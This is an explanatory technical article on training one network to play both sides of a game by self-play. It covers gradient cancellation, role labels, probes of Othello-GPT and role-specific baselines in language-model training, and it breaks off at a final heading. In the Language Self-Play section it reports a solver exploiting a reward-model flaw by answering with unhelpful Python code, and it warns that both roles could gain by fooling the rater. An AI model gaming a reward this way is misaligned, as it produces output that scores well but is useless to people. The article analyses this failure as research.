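AlphaGo Zero also keeps the two sides separate, but it does so by searching for each player's best moves rather than by weighting moves by returns.

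### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Let x be the policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows what each option earns against x. The middle columns show each result multiplied by how often x plays the opposing option.

| Option | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
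| Paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The return of x against a copy of itself is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.25) = 0, and it cannot rise. But paper earns more than x's average and scissors earns less, so the one-sided gradient makes paper more probable and scissors less probable.

The update is easy to follow if the network is just three adjustable scores, one per option. *Softmax* turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A tie between two copies leaves the scores unchanged, while a decisive game adds one step to the winning option's score and subtracts one step from the losing option's score.

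Paper meets rock in 25% of games, rock meets scissors in 25%, and scissors meets paper in 12.5%. The rest are ties. The average changes are therefore:

- Rock: +0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- Paper: +0.25 − 0.125 = +0.125
- Scissors: +0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125

If the program adds these numbers to the scores, the new policy plays rock 49.8% of the time, paper 28.2% and scissors 22.0%. It gains about 0.016 a round against the old policy. It still averages zero against itself, so a chart of self-play results would not show the improvement.

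Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, state the general form of this calculation. They use a zero-sum game to rank AI models by human preferences, and they put the payoffs in a matrix A. For a policy π, the list of what each option earns against π is Aπ, the last column of the table above. The policy's return against itself is πᵀAπ, which multiplies each entry of that list by the probability of the option and adds up the results. This is always zero because the payoff of option i against option j is the negative of the payoff of j against i. What Ma and colleagues call the *self-play operator* contains the list Aπ, not the total. (It has a minus sign because they set the problem up as minimisation.)

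One version also subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff, such as the cost of using an expensive model. When the two policies are identical, the penalties cancel, as the returns do. But each player's one-sided gradient still includes that player's own penalty, so the penalty affects training.

Ma and colleagues also prove that a policy is an equilibrium of their game exactly when no available change would, to a first approximation, raise a player's return against that same policy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move earns zero on average against the policy that plays each a third of the time, so the average update is zero there. The full gradient is zero there too, but it is also zero for every other policy, including x.

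The sampled update, however, gives no information about moves the network never plays. If the network always plays rock, every game is a tie and the scores never change, even though paper would win every game. In practice, programs need some randomness in play for the one-sided gradient to be informative.

### Why there may be no single objective

If every update followed the gradient of one fixed function, it would be natural to call that function the thing training maximises. For some games there is such a function. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game *transitive* if each network has a rating f and the result is the difference in ratings:

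φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The opponent's rating is a constant here, so the direction that raises v's return is the gradient of f, whoever the opponent is. Self-play therefore raises the rating, even though the score between the two copies stays at zero. Similarly, two runners who always train together and finish level can both get faster.

The Elo system, which chess and Go players use, is a close relative. It turns the difference in ratings into a probability of winning:

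P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a positive constant. The gradient still points in the direction that raises f, but its size depends on the gap between the players. It is largest when they are equally strong. If v already wins 99% of games, it is only about 4% as large. A copy of itself is therefore the opponent against which a network's score reveals least about its strength, but also the one that gives the strongest signal for improving. Balduzzi and colleagues make the related point that training against a fixed, much weaker opponent eventually teaches almost nothing.

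Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating, because the rating would have to put paper above rock, scissors above paper and rock above scissors. A round trip through three policies shows that the gradual updates don't follow any less obvious function either.

If each of the three policies plays one option half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the paper-heavy policy gains 0.0625 a round on average against the rock-heavy policy. The scissors-heavy policy gains the same against the paper-heavy one, and the rock-heavy policy gains the same against the scissors-heavy one.

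Suppose the three probabilities are themselves the weights, and the policy moves in a straight line from rock-heavy to paper-heavy. Multiplying the length of each small step by the one-sided gradient's component along the path, then adding up the results, gives +0.0625. Continuing to the scissors-heavy policy adds another 0.0625, and so does returning to the rock-heavy policy. These gradients can't all belong to one function, because its value would have risen by 0.1875 over a trip that ended where it began.

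In games where each player has separate weights, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) see no reason to expect the players' combined updates to be the gradient of a single function. Their general test, in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, requires the update to one weight to respond to a change in a second weight exactly as the update to the second responds to a change in the first.

Their smallest example fails the test. One player controls a number x and tries to make xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make xy large. The best push on x is then −y, and the best push on y is x. Raising y by 1 lowers the push on x by 1, but raising x by 1 increases the push on y by 1. These pushes circle around the equilibrium, so it is uncertain whether training ever settles.

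Sharing the weights doesn't remove this problem. In the *disc game* of Balduzzi and colleagues, each network consists of just two weights, and the result is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

When both sides have the same weights v, the one-sided gradient is (v₂, −v₁). Its first component increases as v₂ increases, but its second decreases as v₁ increases, so this game fails the same test.

Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that every functional-form game is the sum of a transitive part and a *cyclic* part. In the cyclic part, each network's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Most games have both parts, so self-play usually combines steps that raise a network's rating with steps that only improve its results against particular opponents.

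Each training step still has an objective, which is to beat the network with its current weights. The step changes those weights, so the next step has a slightly different objective. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore describe self-play as a sequence of objectives rather than a single fixed one.

### When the signal really does vanish

Some self-play implementations do remove the learning signal. The clearest example involves *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It usually then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

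*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* considers a model that receives a table of payoffs and writes down a strategy for both the row player and the column player. The paper proves that the game contributes nothing to the update if each output is scored twice, with a reward of r as the row player and −r as the column player, and all these rewards are put in one group.

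Suppose two outputs earn 0.7 and 0.1 as the row player. As the column player they earn −0.7 and −0.1. The average of the four rewards is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are:

| | As row player | As column player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | +1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Output 2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

An output's two advantages multiply the same gradient direction, the one that makes that text more probable. Their contributions are equal and opposite, so they cancel in every batch, whatever the rewards are. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the full gradient cancels only on average over many games.

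The theorem requires that one output receive both rewards, which must be exact opposites and enter the same group. It leaves out the *KL penalty*, a common addition that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself. This penalty can still change the weights, but it carries no information about who is winning. According to the paper, the result does not apply to self-play with separate copies of the policy, or to groups that treat the two roles differently.

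Splitting the group by role alone would not help, because the same text would still receive both rewards. The row rewards of 0.7 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The column rewards of −0.7 and −0.1 give advantages of −1 and +1, so each output's two advantages still add up to zero.

Ordinary self-play avoids this cancellation because each side samples its own moves. If the winner's and the loser's outputs enter one GRPO group with rewards of +1 and −1, the average is again zero, but the advantages apply to different texts. Training therefore makes the winning text more probable and the losing text less probable. If both copies happen to choose the same move, the updates would cancel, but in rock-paper-scissors that is a tie, so both returns are zero anyway.

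*Tempo-Zero* (2026) uses GRPO to train one set of weights both to ask questions about videos and to answer them. It compares questions in groups of four and answers in groups of eight, and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Because questions and answers are different texts, their rewards never cancel on the same output. The program skips any group whose rewards are all equal, since every advantage in it would be zero.

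*Equilibrium Residuals* avoids the cancellation by changing the reward. It gives each output a higher reward the closer its pair of strategies is to an equilibrium, so the row and column players no longer have opposite rewards for the same text. The model trained only on games with two or three options per player. On new games with five options each, its success rate, counting the best of four attempts, rose from 2% to an average of 37% across three training runs, which ranged from 14% to 58%.

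The rewards sum to zero both in ordinary self-play and in the case where GRPO learns nothing. The learning signal comes from how the program assigns them to moves. The network can learn which moves win if the winner's moves get +1 and the loser's get −1, but it learns nothing from the game if both rewards go to the same output.

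## How does one network know which side it is on?

In rock-paper-scissors, neither copy of the network can tell which player it is. It doesn't need to, because a good choice for one player is equally good for the other. In noughts and crosses, X and O often need different squares, but the network can tell its side from the board, because X moves when there are equally many Xs and Os, and O moves when there is one more X than O. Training becomes difficult when the two sides need to act differently but receive the same input.

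### Matching pennies

In *matching pennies*, two players each show one face of a coin at the same time. The matcher wins if the faces match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

Suppose one network plays both roles and receives no information about which one it has. It can then have only one policy, which is to play heads with some probability p. To find the one-sided gradients, let the matcher play heads with probability q and the mismatcher with probability r. The matcher's expected return is

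qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) − q(1 − r) − (1 − q)r = (2q − 1)(2r − 1)

and the mismatcher's is the negative of this. The matcher's return changes at a rate of 2(2r − 1) as q rises, and the mismatcher's changes at a rate of −2(2q − 1) as r rises. With shared weights and no label, q and r both equal p:

matcher's one-sided gradient = 2(2p − 1)

mismatcher's one-sided gradient = −2(2p − 1)

The matcher's and mismatcher's gradients add up to zero for every probability p of playing heads. If the network plays heads 70% of the time, for example, the gradients are +0.8 for the matcher and −0.8 for the mismatcher. Even if the network always plays heads, and so loses every game as the mismatcher, the summed gradient doesn't move it towards tails.

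Individual games can still change the weights. When the coins agree, both copies made the same choice, so their updates cancel exactly. When the coins differ, the mismatcher wins, and the update favours the face it showed. That face is equally likely to be heads or tails, so p wanders at random.

An extra input that names the role would solve this. The network could then have separate values of q and r, and each gradient would change its own value. The values might still circle the equilibrium, like x and y in the earlier example, but the update would at least contain information about how to play each role.

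### Which games need a label?

The same calculation works for any game with a payoff matrix A, whose rows are the first player's options and whose columns are the second player's. (Both players need the same list of options.) If they use policies x and y, the first player's return is xᵀAy. The one-sided gradients are Ay for the first player and −Aᵀx for the second, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. When both players use x, the sum is

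shared update ∝ Ax − Aᵀx = (A − Aᵀ)x

In rock-paper-scissors, swapping the rows and columns of the payoff matrix A reverses every sign, so Aᵀ = −A and the update (A − Aᵀ)x equals 2Ax. Since Ax lists what each option earns against x, the network can learn without a label for which side it is on. In matching pennies, swapping rows and columns leaves A unchanged, so the update is zero and the network can't learn without a label.

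Many games fall between these extremes. Suppose the matcher loses 2 instead of 1 when it shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails. At equilibrium the matcher plays heads 40% of the time and the mismatcher 60%, so no single p is right for both. The shared update is now −(1 − p) for heads and +p for tails. This favours tails for every p, so training produces a network that always plays tails. An opponent who knows its own role will win every game against this network by showing tails as the matcher and heads as the mismatcher.

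Training has solved a different game, in which a coin toss assigns the roles and neither player learns the result. In that game, a player who chooses heads against tails loses 2 as the matcher and wins 1 as the mismatcher, for an average of −0.5. Tails is therefore the better choice for a player who doesn't know its role. In ordinary matching pennies, every combination of choices averages zero over the toss, so there is nothing to learn.

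### Adding a label

This problem arises in a more general form when teams of agents are trained with shared weights. A single network seems to force the same behaviour on every agent, so researchers began adding an identifying signal to each agent's observations. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this *agent indication* and note that in competitive games, shared weights with agent indication amount to naive self-play.

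The proof that one shared policy is enough has two steps. First, if no observation can ever reach two different agents, one policy can reproduce any set of separate policies, because each observation identifies the agent receiving it and the shared policy can act as that agent's own policy would. Second, if some observations can reach several agents, adding the agent's number to each observation ensures that no two agents receive the same one, so the first step applies.

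This argument shows that a suitable shared policy exists, but not that training will find it. Terry and colleagues present it as a proof that agent indication allows convergence to optimal policies, which seems too strong. "Optimal" also needs qualifying in a zero-sum game, because the best policy for one side depends on what the other side does.

They also compared four ways of adding the label to an image observation: adding a chequered channel, adding a channel that is all black or all white, adding an inverted copy of the image, and replacing the image with an inverted copy. A control had no label. The best method varied a lot across the five games. In a game where prospectors dig for gold and bankers deposit it, the best settings with a black or white channel scored 40, while the best with an inverted image scored 12. In a game for two identical partners, six of the ten best settings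 had no label.

Pong was the only competitive game of the five. The inverted copy took the top four places, but the scores against the built-in opponent ranged from −18.5 to −20.3, where −21 means losing every point. These results are weak evidence about which label is best for self-play.

A label can also select part of the network. Lees and Matiisen (2026), in *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, trained a network to play an old Nordic board game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king and eight defenders try to help him escape to a corner. The input shows the pieces as friendly or enemy, as in AlphaZero, and includes a grid for the side to move. The network also has a separate set of outputs for each role, and the program reads the set for the player to move. Most of the weights are still shared, because both sets use the same analysis of the board. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in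 *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, assign each type of agent its own region of a shared network.

For language models, the label is usually a sentence. The prompt in *PolicyEvol-Agent* (2025) gives the names of the model's character, the game and the opponent, followed by the rules and what the character can currently observe. In *LLM-Gomoku* (2025), the Black and White players use the same model to choose strategies for their own positions in gomoku, a five-in-a-row game.

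### Always playing "me"

A program can transform the board so that the network always seems to play the same side and doesn't need to be told which side it is on. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program that does this and has no colour input. When Black is to move, the program reflects the board so that Black's home row comes first, and swaps the colours of all the pieces. The network's 52 input grids show "own" pawns, the "opponent" queen and so on, where "own" means belonging to the player to move.

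Leaving out the player's colour loses nothing important in chess. Apart from White moving first, the rules treat the colours alike, so a position with White to move and its flipped counterpart with Black to move have the same value and equivalent best moves. AlphaZero's colour input is therefore only a convenience in chess, but the network needs it in Go because of komi. Braun's program, trained from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics cards, reached a rating of about 3,250 on a scale based on the chess program Stockfish.

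A network that is told its side can play White and Black differently, but it has to learn separately that White's tricks also work for Black. Braun's network has a single policy for the player to move. It receives the same input for a position and its flipped version, so it must treat them identically, and whatever it learns from Black's moves applies immediately to White's.

Redrawing the board from the mover's point of view doesn't always hide the side. A noughts-and-crosses network that sees only "my marks" and "the opponent's marks" could still tell that it is X whenever the two counts are equal, because X moves first. Redrawing also can't make an asymmetric game symmetric. In a symmetric zero-sum game, two players who make the same choice must draw. Matching pennies has no draws, so no relabelling of heads and tails can make the game the same for both players.

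Jaśkowski (2014), in *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation*, compared redrawing with an older method in Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of enemy discs by turning them over to their own colour. The players used a small scoring formula to rate the position after each possible move. In *output negation*, the formula always rates positions for Black, so Black picks the highest score and White the lowest, as in the simplest version of TD-Gammon. In *board inversion*, the program turns over all the discs when it plays White, and then picks the highest score. (A third option, separate formulas for the two colours, doubles the number of weights and prevents either colour from learning from the other's games.)

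Board inversion produced better players than output negation for both formula designs Jaśkowski tested, with ten training runs each, and the results varied less between runs. The training games were against a fixed, hand-made opponent, so this isn't direct evidence about self-play. Output negation probably did worse because the formula has to rate some positions where White moves next and others where Black does, with no input to indicate which. Under board inversion, the opponent always moves next. Jaśkowski could not enter the best player in an online Othello league because the league accepted only players that used output negation.

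Physical games can also be represented from the player's own viewpoint. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots to box and wrestle, and divide the state of the game into "me" and "foe". One part of the policy receives both and selects a skill, such as a type of attack. Another part moves the limbs and receives information only about the robot's own body. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar similarly mark each unit as friendly or hostile.

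### "Mine" and "theirs" inside Othello-GPT

In these systems, programmers decided how to describe the two sides, but a network called Othello-GPT developed its own description. It was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello, written as lists of squares with no board and no colours. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the players in these games chose uniformly at random among the legal moves.

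*Emergent World Representations* (2022) used *probes* to test whether this network represents the board internally. A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact, here the contents of a square, from the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. A linear probe only adds up these numbers with fixed weights, so if it succeeds, the network must hold the information in a fairly direct form.

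Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes were more accurate when the labels were relative to the player to move. Probes for "black", "white" or "empty" were right about 75% of the time at best, while probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player to move, reached 99.6%. The network still held information about black and white, which more complex probes recovered with almost 99% accuracy. A linear probe can't turn "mine" into "black" because it would have to reverse its answer on every other move, and a fixed weighted sum can't do that.

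Even 75% may exaggerate how directly the network represents black and white. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the probes with a simple method that is given who placed each disc but ignores later captures. For black and white, this method was right 80% of the time and the linear probe 74% in Garg's comparison, so the probe gave no evidence that the network represents more than who placed each disc. For "mine" and "theirs", the simple method scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

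A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may never use it. Changing the information and watching the output can show that behaviour depends on it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this distinction, using Othello-GPT as its example.

In the second test, Nanda and colleagues pushed the network's internal numbers in the direction for "mine" at a square that held an opponent's disc, then checked whether its predicted moves were legal on the altered board. It averaged 0.10 wrong predictions with the push and 2.72 without it. The network therefore uses its record of who owns each disc to work out which moves are legal.

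In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), removing the directions that linear probes had found reduced newly trained linear probes to chance, which suggests that the network had no second linear copy of the board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced the 192 separate directions for 64 squares and three contents with a smaller model that describes squares and contents separately. In this model, a single axis distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's on every square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a similar result for chess networks trained on written game records, where linear probes worked for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

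Othello-GPT learned from random games, and nothing in its training rewarded winning, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is on either player's side. The label "mine" is useful because the rules of Othello define a legal move relative to the player making it. The label follows the player to move rather than Black or White, so an untouched disc changes from "mine" to "theirs" as soon as the turn passes.

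### Chess and Go networks that play to win

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke down the computation of a network from Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) into simpler units called *features*. One feature in the first layer was active only on the player's own pawns, and another only on the opponent's knights. This is less surprising than it was in Othello-GPT, because AlphaZero's input already separates the two players' pieces.

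The features affect which move the network chooses. In one position, White could checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29% and slightly preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off the own-pawn feature on one square near White's king, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91%. Removing the actual pawn from the board had almost the same effect. The network had apparently given too much weight to defending its king.

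A later layer contains features that track who is winning. One tends to be active when the network's forecast for the player to move is above +0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. With these features, the network comes closer to having a side than Othello-GPT does, since its training rewarded forecasting results and imitating a search that looks for wins. But the forecast is also relative to the player to move, so a high forecast normally becomes a low one when the turn passes.

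There is less evidence for Go. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) mentions work that read predictions from the intermediate layers of the Go program Leela Zero, but only to measure how much those predictions differed. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes probes that use a Go network's internal numbers to predict which technical terms human commentators will use. Neither result concerns which side the network is playing.

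The same paper gives an example from Hex, another board game, of a program not acting on information in its network. Researchers found that the network contained information about which cells no longer mattered, yet the program still played moves there. Similarly, a network could accurately represent which pieces belong to its side and still choose moves that don't help that side.

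## What goes wrong when opposed roles share one network?

A network that can distinguish its roles may still learn to play them badly. Its baseline may not account for one role being easier than the other, so the update credits moves for an advantage that came from the role. An update for one role may worsen play in the other, because both use the same weights. The rewards may also not be strictly opposed, so that the same bad habit earns reward in both roles. Giving each role its own weights would only stop updates for one role from harming the other.

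### A baseline for each game and role

SPIRAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains one language model on both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources they value differently. On each turn the model writes its reasoning and then its move, and the training update applies to both.

The roles are not equally easy. Moving first helps in noughts and crosses, and the two players in Kuhn poker have different information. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of returns for every combination of game and role, six in all. Liu and colleagues call this *role-conditioned advantage estimation*. After each game, the program calculates:

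new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × return

advantage = return − new baseline

Suppose X wins 80% of games, draws 10% and loses 10%. X's average return is then +0.7 and O's is −0.7. The average over both roles is zero, as in any zero-sum game, so a single baseline for both roles would be the same as no baseline at all. Once the running averages have settled, the advantages are roughly:

| Result | Either role, one shared baseline | X, own baseline | O, own baseline |
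|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +1 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Draw | 0 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Loss | −1 | −1.7 | −0.3 |

With the shared baseline, a draw has no effect on the weights, although it is a good result for O and a poor one for X. Most of what the model writes as X becomes more probable, including bad reasoning in games that X won anyway. These errors in the updates cancel out over enough games, because a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, but they add a lot of noise. In this example, separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage from 0.9 to 0.41.

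When Liu and colleagues trained the model without the role baselines, it stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often just a move such as "bet". The paper gives different times for this "thinking collapse": about 100, 150 and 200 training steps. The model's score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. The size of the updates fluctuated wildly, then dropped almost to zero. With the role baselines, responses stayed between about 1,300 and 1,500 characters, and the score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

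Liu and colleagues blame the noise, which fits the erratic updates. It is less clear why noise should make the model stop reasoning instead of reasoning badly. The lack of a KL penalty in training may have contributed, since nothing kept the model close to its original way of writing.

### Better reasoning for either player

With the role baselines, SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 winning game records from a larger model raised it to only 39.7%. Models that had already received more training gained less. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%.

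The benchmarks have no opposing sides, so these gains are in reasoning rather than in playing a particular side. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet can work out that calling would lose two chips and folding only one. This calculation is equally useful to both players. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for such reasoning patterns in the model's writing. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of game records but only 28% of solutions.

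The size of the gain is less certain. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on the same base model. They tested it on 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition, a set small enough that a few answers make a large difference. The score fell from 50% before training to 45% after it, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same competition.

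### When role baselines are not enough

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2025) applies the same idea to GRPO by putting each role's games in a separate group. It also separates the roles when training on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players receive the same reward. Role baselines are therefore useful whenever one role can expect a higher return than another, even if their rewards are not opposed.

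A running average needs many games to become accurate, which is a problem when there are many kinds of game. In the GameSmith project, Li and colleagues had a language model invent 26 new games. Variants, such as noughts and crosses without the centre square on the first move, brought the collection to 336. Most variants come up only a few times in training. SPIRAL's running average moves 5% of the way toward each new result, so a baseline that starts at zero has covered only 23% of the distance to its proper value after five games.

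Li and colleagues replaced these running averages with a method called CRAB, which combines two estimates:

- the average return in other games from the same batch with the same rules and role
- a prediction from the game's description, fitted to the results of earlier batches

When the program plays a variant five times in a batch, the baseline for each game gives equal weight to the average return of the other four games and the prediction. If the average is +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is, so a player gets less credit for winning from an easy position.

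After learning from a larger model's games, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.5% on 13 benchmarks. Self-play with SPIRAL's baselines then raised this to 62.7%, and self-play with CRAB raised it to 64.9%. CRAB improved the average on all four models, while SPIRAL's baselines slightly lowered it on two of them. Scores with SPIRAL's baselines typically peaked within the first 40 steps and then fell well below the starting point. CRAB changes both the baseline for the game and the credit for positions, so this comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

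If every game ends the same way, the policy has nothing to learn from, even with an accurate baseline. If O always wins, the baselines settle at −1 for X and +1 for O, and every advantage is zero. *Breaking the Impasse* describes this in conversation games such as bargaining. During training on a negotiation game, the average reward and the length of games rose, but the win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. The average game return over both players can't rise in a zero-sum game, so the higher reward presumably came from the bonus for correctly formatted output.

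When results become uniform and the baselines stop moving, the paper's remedy raises the baseline for the most common result and lowers it for rarer ones. In the negotiation game, the resulting model scored 32% on average against three commercial models, compared with 17% for SPIRAL. But the new baseline depends on how the game ended, and therefore on the player's moves, so it changes the average direction of training and adds an incentive to produce unusual results. That may help in open-ended conversation, but perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, so the rule would push the model away from perfect play.

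### When one role's update harms the other

Call the one-sided gradients of two roles g_A and g_B. If a program adds them and takes a small step of size η, role B's expected return against its current opponent changes by approximately

η × (g_B · g_B + g_A · g_B)

The dot product multiplies matching components and adds the results. The first term is the effect of B's own update and is never negative. The second is the side effect of A's update. If g_A = (3, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1), the terms are 2 and −3, so the step makes the network worse at role B.

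Opposed rewards don't necessarily produce opposed gradients. The two roles' gradients are exactly opposite in matching pennies without a role label, but identical in rock-paper-scissors, so there each copy's games help the other copy learn. With separate weights, updating one role doesn't change the other's policy, for better or worse. Whether to share weights depends on how much the roles have to learn in common.

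A simulated game of hide-and-seek gives some evidence that sharing a network can help. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders got +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. All the agents used the same policy, and each could observe which team it was on.

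The two teams went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. Hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Hiders moved the ramps out of reach and locked them.
5. Seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters, which the simulated physics unexpectedly allowed.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

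Baker and colleagues also tried separate weights for every agent. This produced the same six stages but took more games, though they don't say how many more. The shared policy took 132 million games to reach the fourth stage.

Sharing weights plausibly helped because both teams have to learn to move around and handle objects. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing between opponents, because Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own weights, so teammates also stopped learning from one another's experience. Two networks, one for each team, might have needed fewer additional games than one per agent.

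Some evidence for separate weights also comes from research on language models. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) start from one model and train a Generator to write tasks and a Solver to complete them. Each task contains a user's request, a list of available software tools and the correct way to call them. Acikgoz and colleagues conclude from their experiments that separate weights are essential, particularly when the roles have different goals and many possible outputs.

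*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) takes the opposite view and uses one model to both write and solve optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan. When the model writes a problem, it must also supply a correct mathematical formulation and working code, which is good practice for solving. Solving problems should in turn help it write valid ones. But Tool-R0's Generator also has to supply the right answer, so a shared skill of this kind doesn't guarantee that sharing weights will work.

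One compromise is to give each role its own *adapter*, a small set of trainable weights added to a large model whose original weights stay fixed. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) finds that two opposed roles can have conflicting gradients in shared weights, and that separate adapters prevent their updates from interfering directly. In *Agon* (2026), which trains two rival policies on top of one model, the second policy adds only about 2% to the number of weights. Liu and colleagues chose a single shared policy for SPIRAL partly to save memory, but adapters weaken that argument. The roles still share the original model's knowledge, although neither benefits directly from the other's training.

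### When both roles can gain

Training programs often weaken the opposition between the two sides by adding other rewards. Yuan and colleagues give each player a bonus of 0.05 for every correctly formatted move. The bonus is small compared with the reward for winning, but both players receive more of it in a longer game.

Feng and colleagues go further. They start with SPIRAL's advantage, multiply it by a score for how general the reasoning is, and add a reward for reasoning that develops during the game:

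new advantage = φ × game advantage + 0.2 × ψ

Another language model supplies the ratings for both scores. φ ranges from 0 to 1 and ψ from −1 to +1. When φ = 0 and ψ = 1, a losing player's game advantage of −0.6 becomes +0.2, so training makes the text that player wrote more probable. Feng and colleagues accept this because they want better reasoning outside games. Their model scored 60% on the AMC problems, compared with 45% in their run of SPIRAL.

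The proposer and solver in systems such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner have partly opposed rewards. In the common version that *CompassPlay* (2026) describes, the proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, but only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. A task that the solver completes once in eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, while an impossible task gives it 0. Both roles therefore gain if an impossible task becomes barely possible. Making the task easier after that raises the solver's reward and lowers the proposer's.

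In Tool-R0, the two roles' interests overlap across a wider range of task difficulty. The Generator gets the highest difficulty reward when the Solver's success rate is around 50%, so if tasks are harder than that, both roles gain from easier ones. Other programs add a separate cooperative goal. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer tries to write questions that the solver can't answer by searching, but the solver must be able to answer them when given relevant documents.

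### Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a strictly opposed version of such a game. One model plays both a Challenger, which writes requests, and a Solver, which answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers. The Solver's reward is its answer's score, and the Challenger's reward is the negative of the average score of the answers to its request.

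Suppose the Solver's answers to one request score 0.8 on average and its answers to another score 0.2. The overall average is 0.5, so the Challenger's advantages are −0.3 for the first request and +0.3 for the second. Training therefore makes the Challenger more likely to write requests like the second. The program compares each of the Solver's answers with the average for the same request, so the Solver can still learn from a difficult request.

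A meaningless request would also produce bad answers and so earn the Challenger a high reward. Kuba and colleagues use a KL penalty to discourage this, but some runs still eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, for example, the Solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, even when this was clearly unhelpful.

The Python answers exploited a flaw in the reward model. They didn't benefit both roles, because a higher score for the Solver always meant a lower reward for the Challenger. Opposed rewards prevent the two roles from gaining at the same time, but they don't ensure that a winning answer is good.

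Kuba and colleagues addressed the problem by making the game less competitive. The original version of the model rates each exchange for clarity and usefulness, and both roles receive this rating. If V is the average answer score and Q the average quality rating, the rewards become:

Solver: V + Q

Challenger: −V + Q

These add up to 2Q, so both roles now gain from clear requests with useful answers. The researchers found that, with this change, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

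Tests of the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used another language model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. An untrained copy would win a third of the comparisons, because ties count separately. In one experiment, the model had already been trained on an existing set of requests and won 40.9%. Further training with strictly opposed rewards lowered this slightly to 40.0%, while training with the shared quality reward raised it to 43.1%. But the shared quality reward made the model worse on everyday chatbot requests.

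The shared reward is only as reliable as the rating. If the model found requests and answers that looked good to the rater but weren't, both roles would gain from producing more of them.

### How one network can be wrong and earn full marks in both roles

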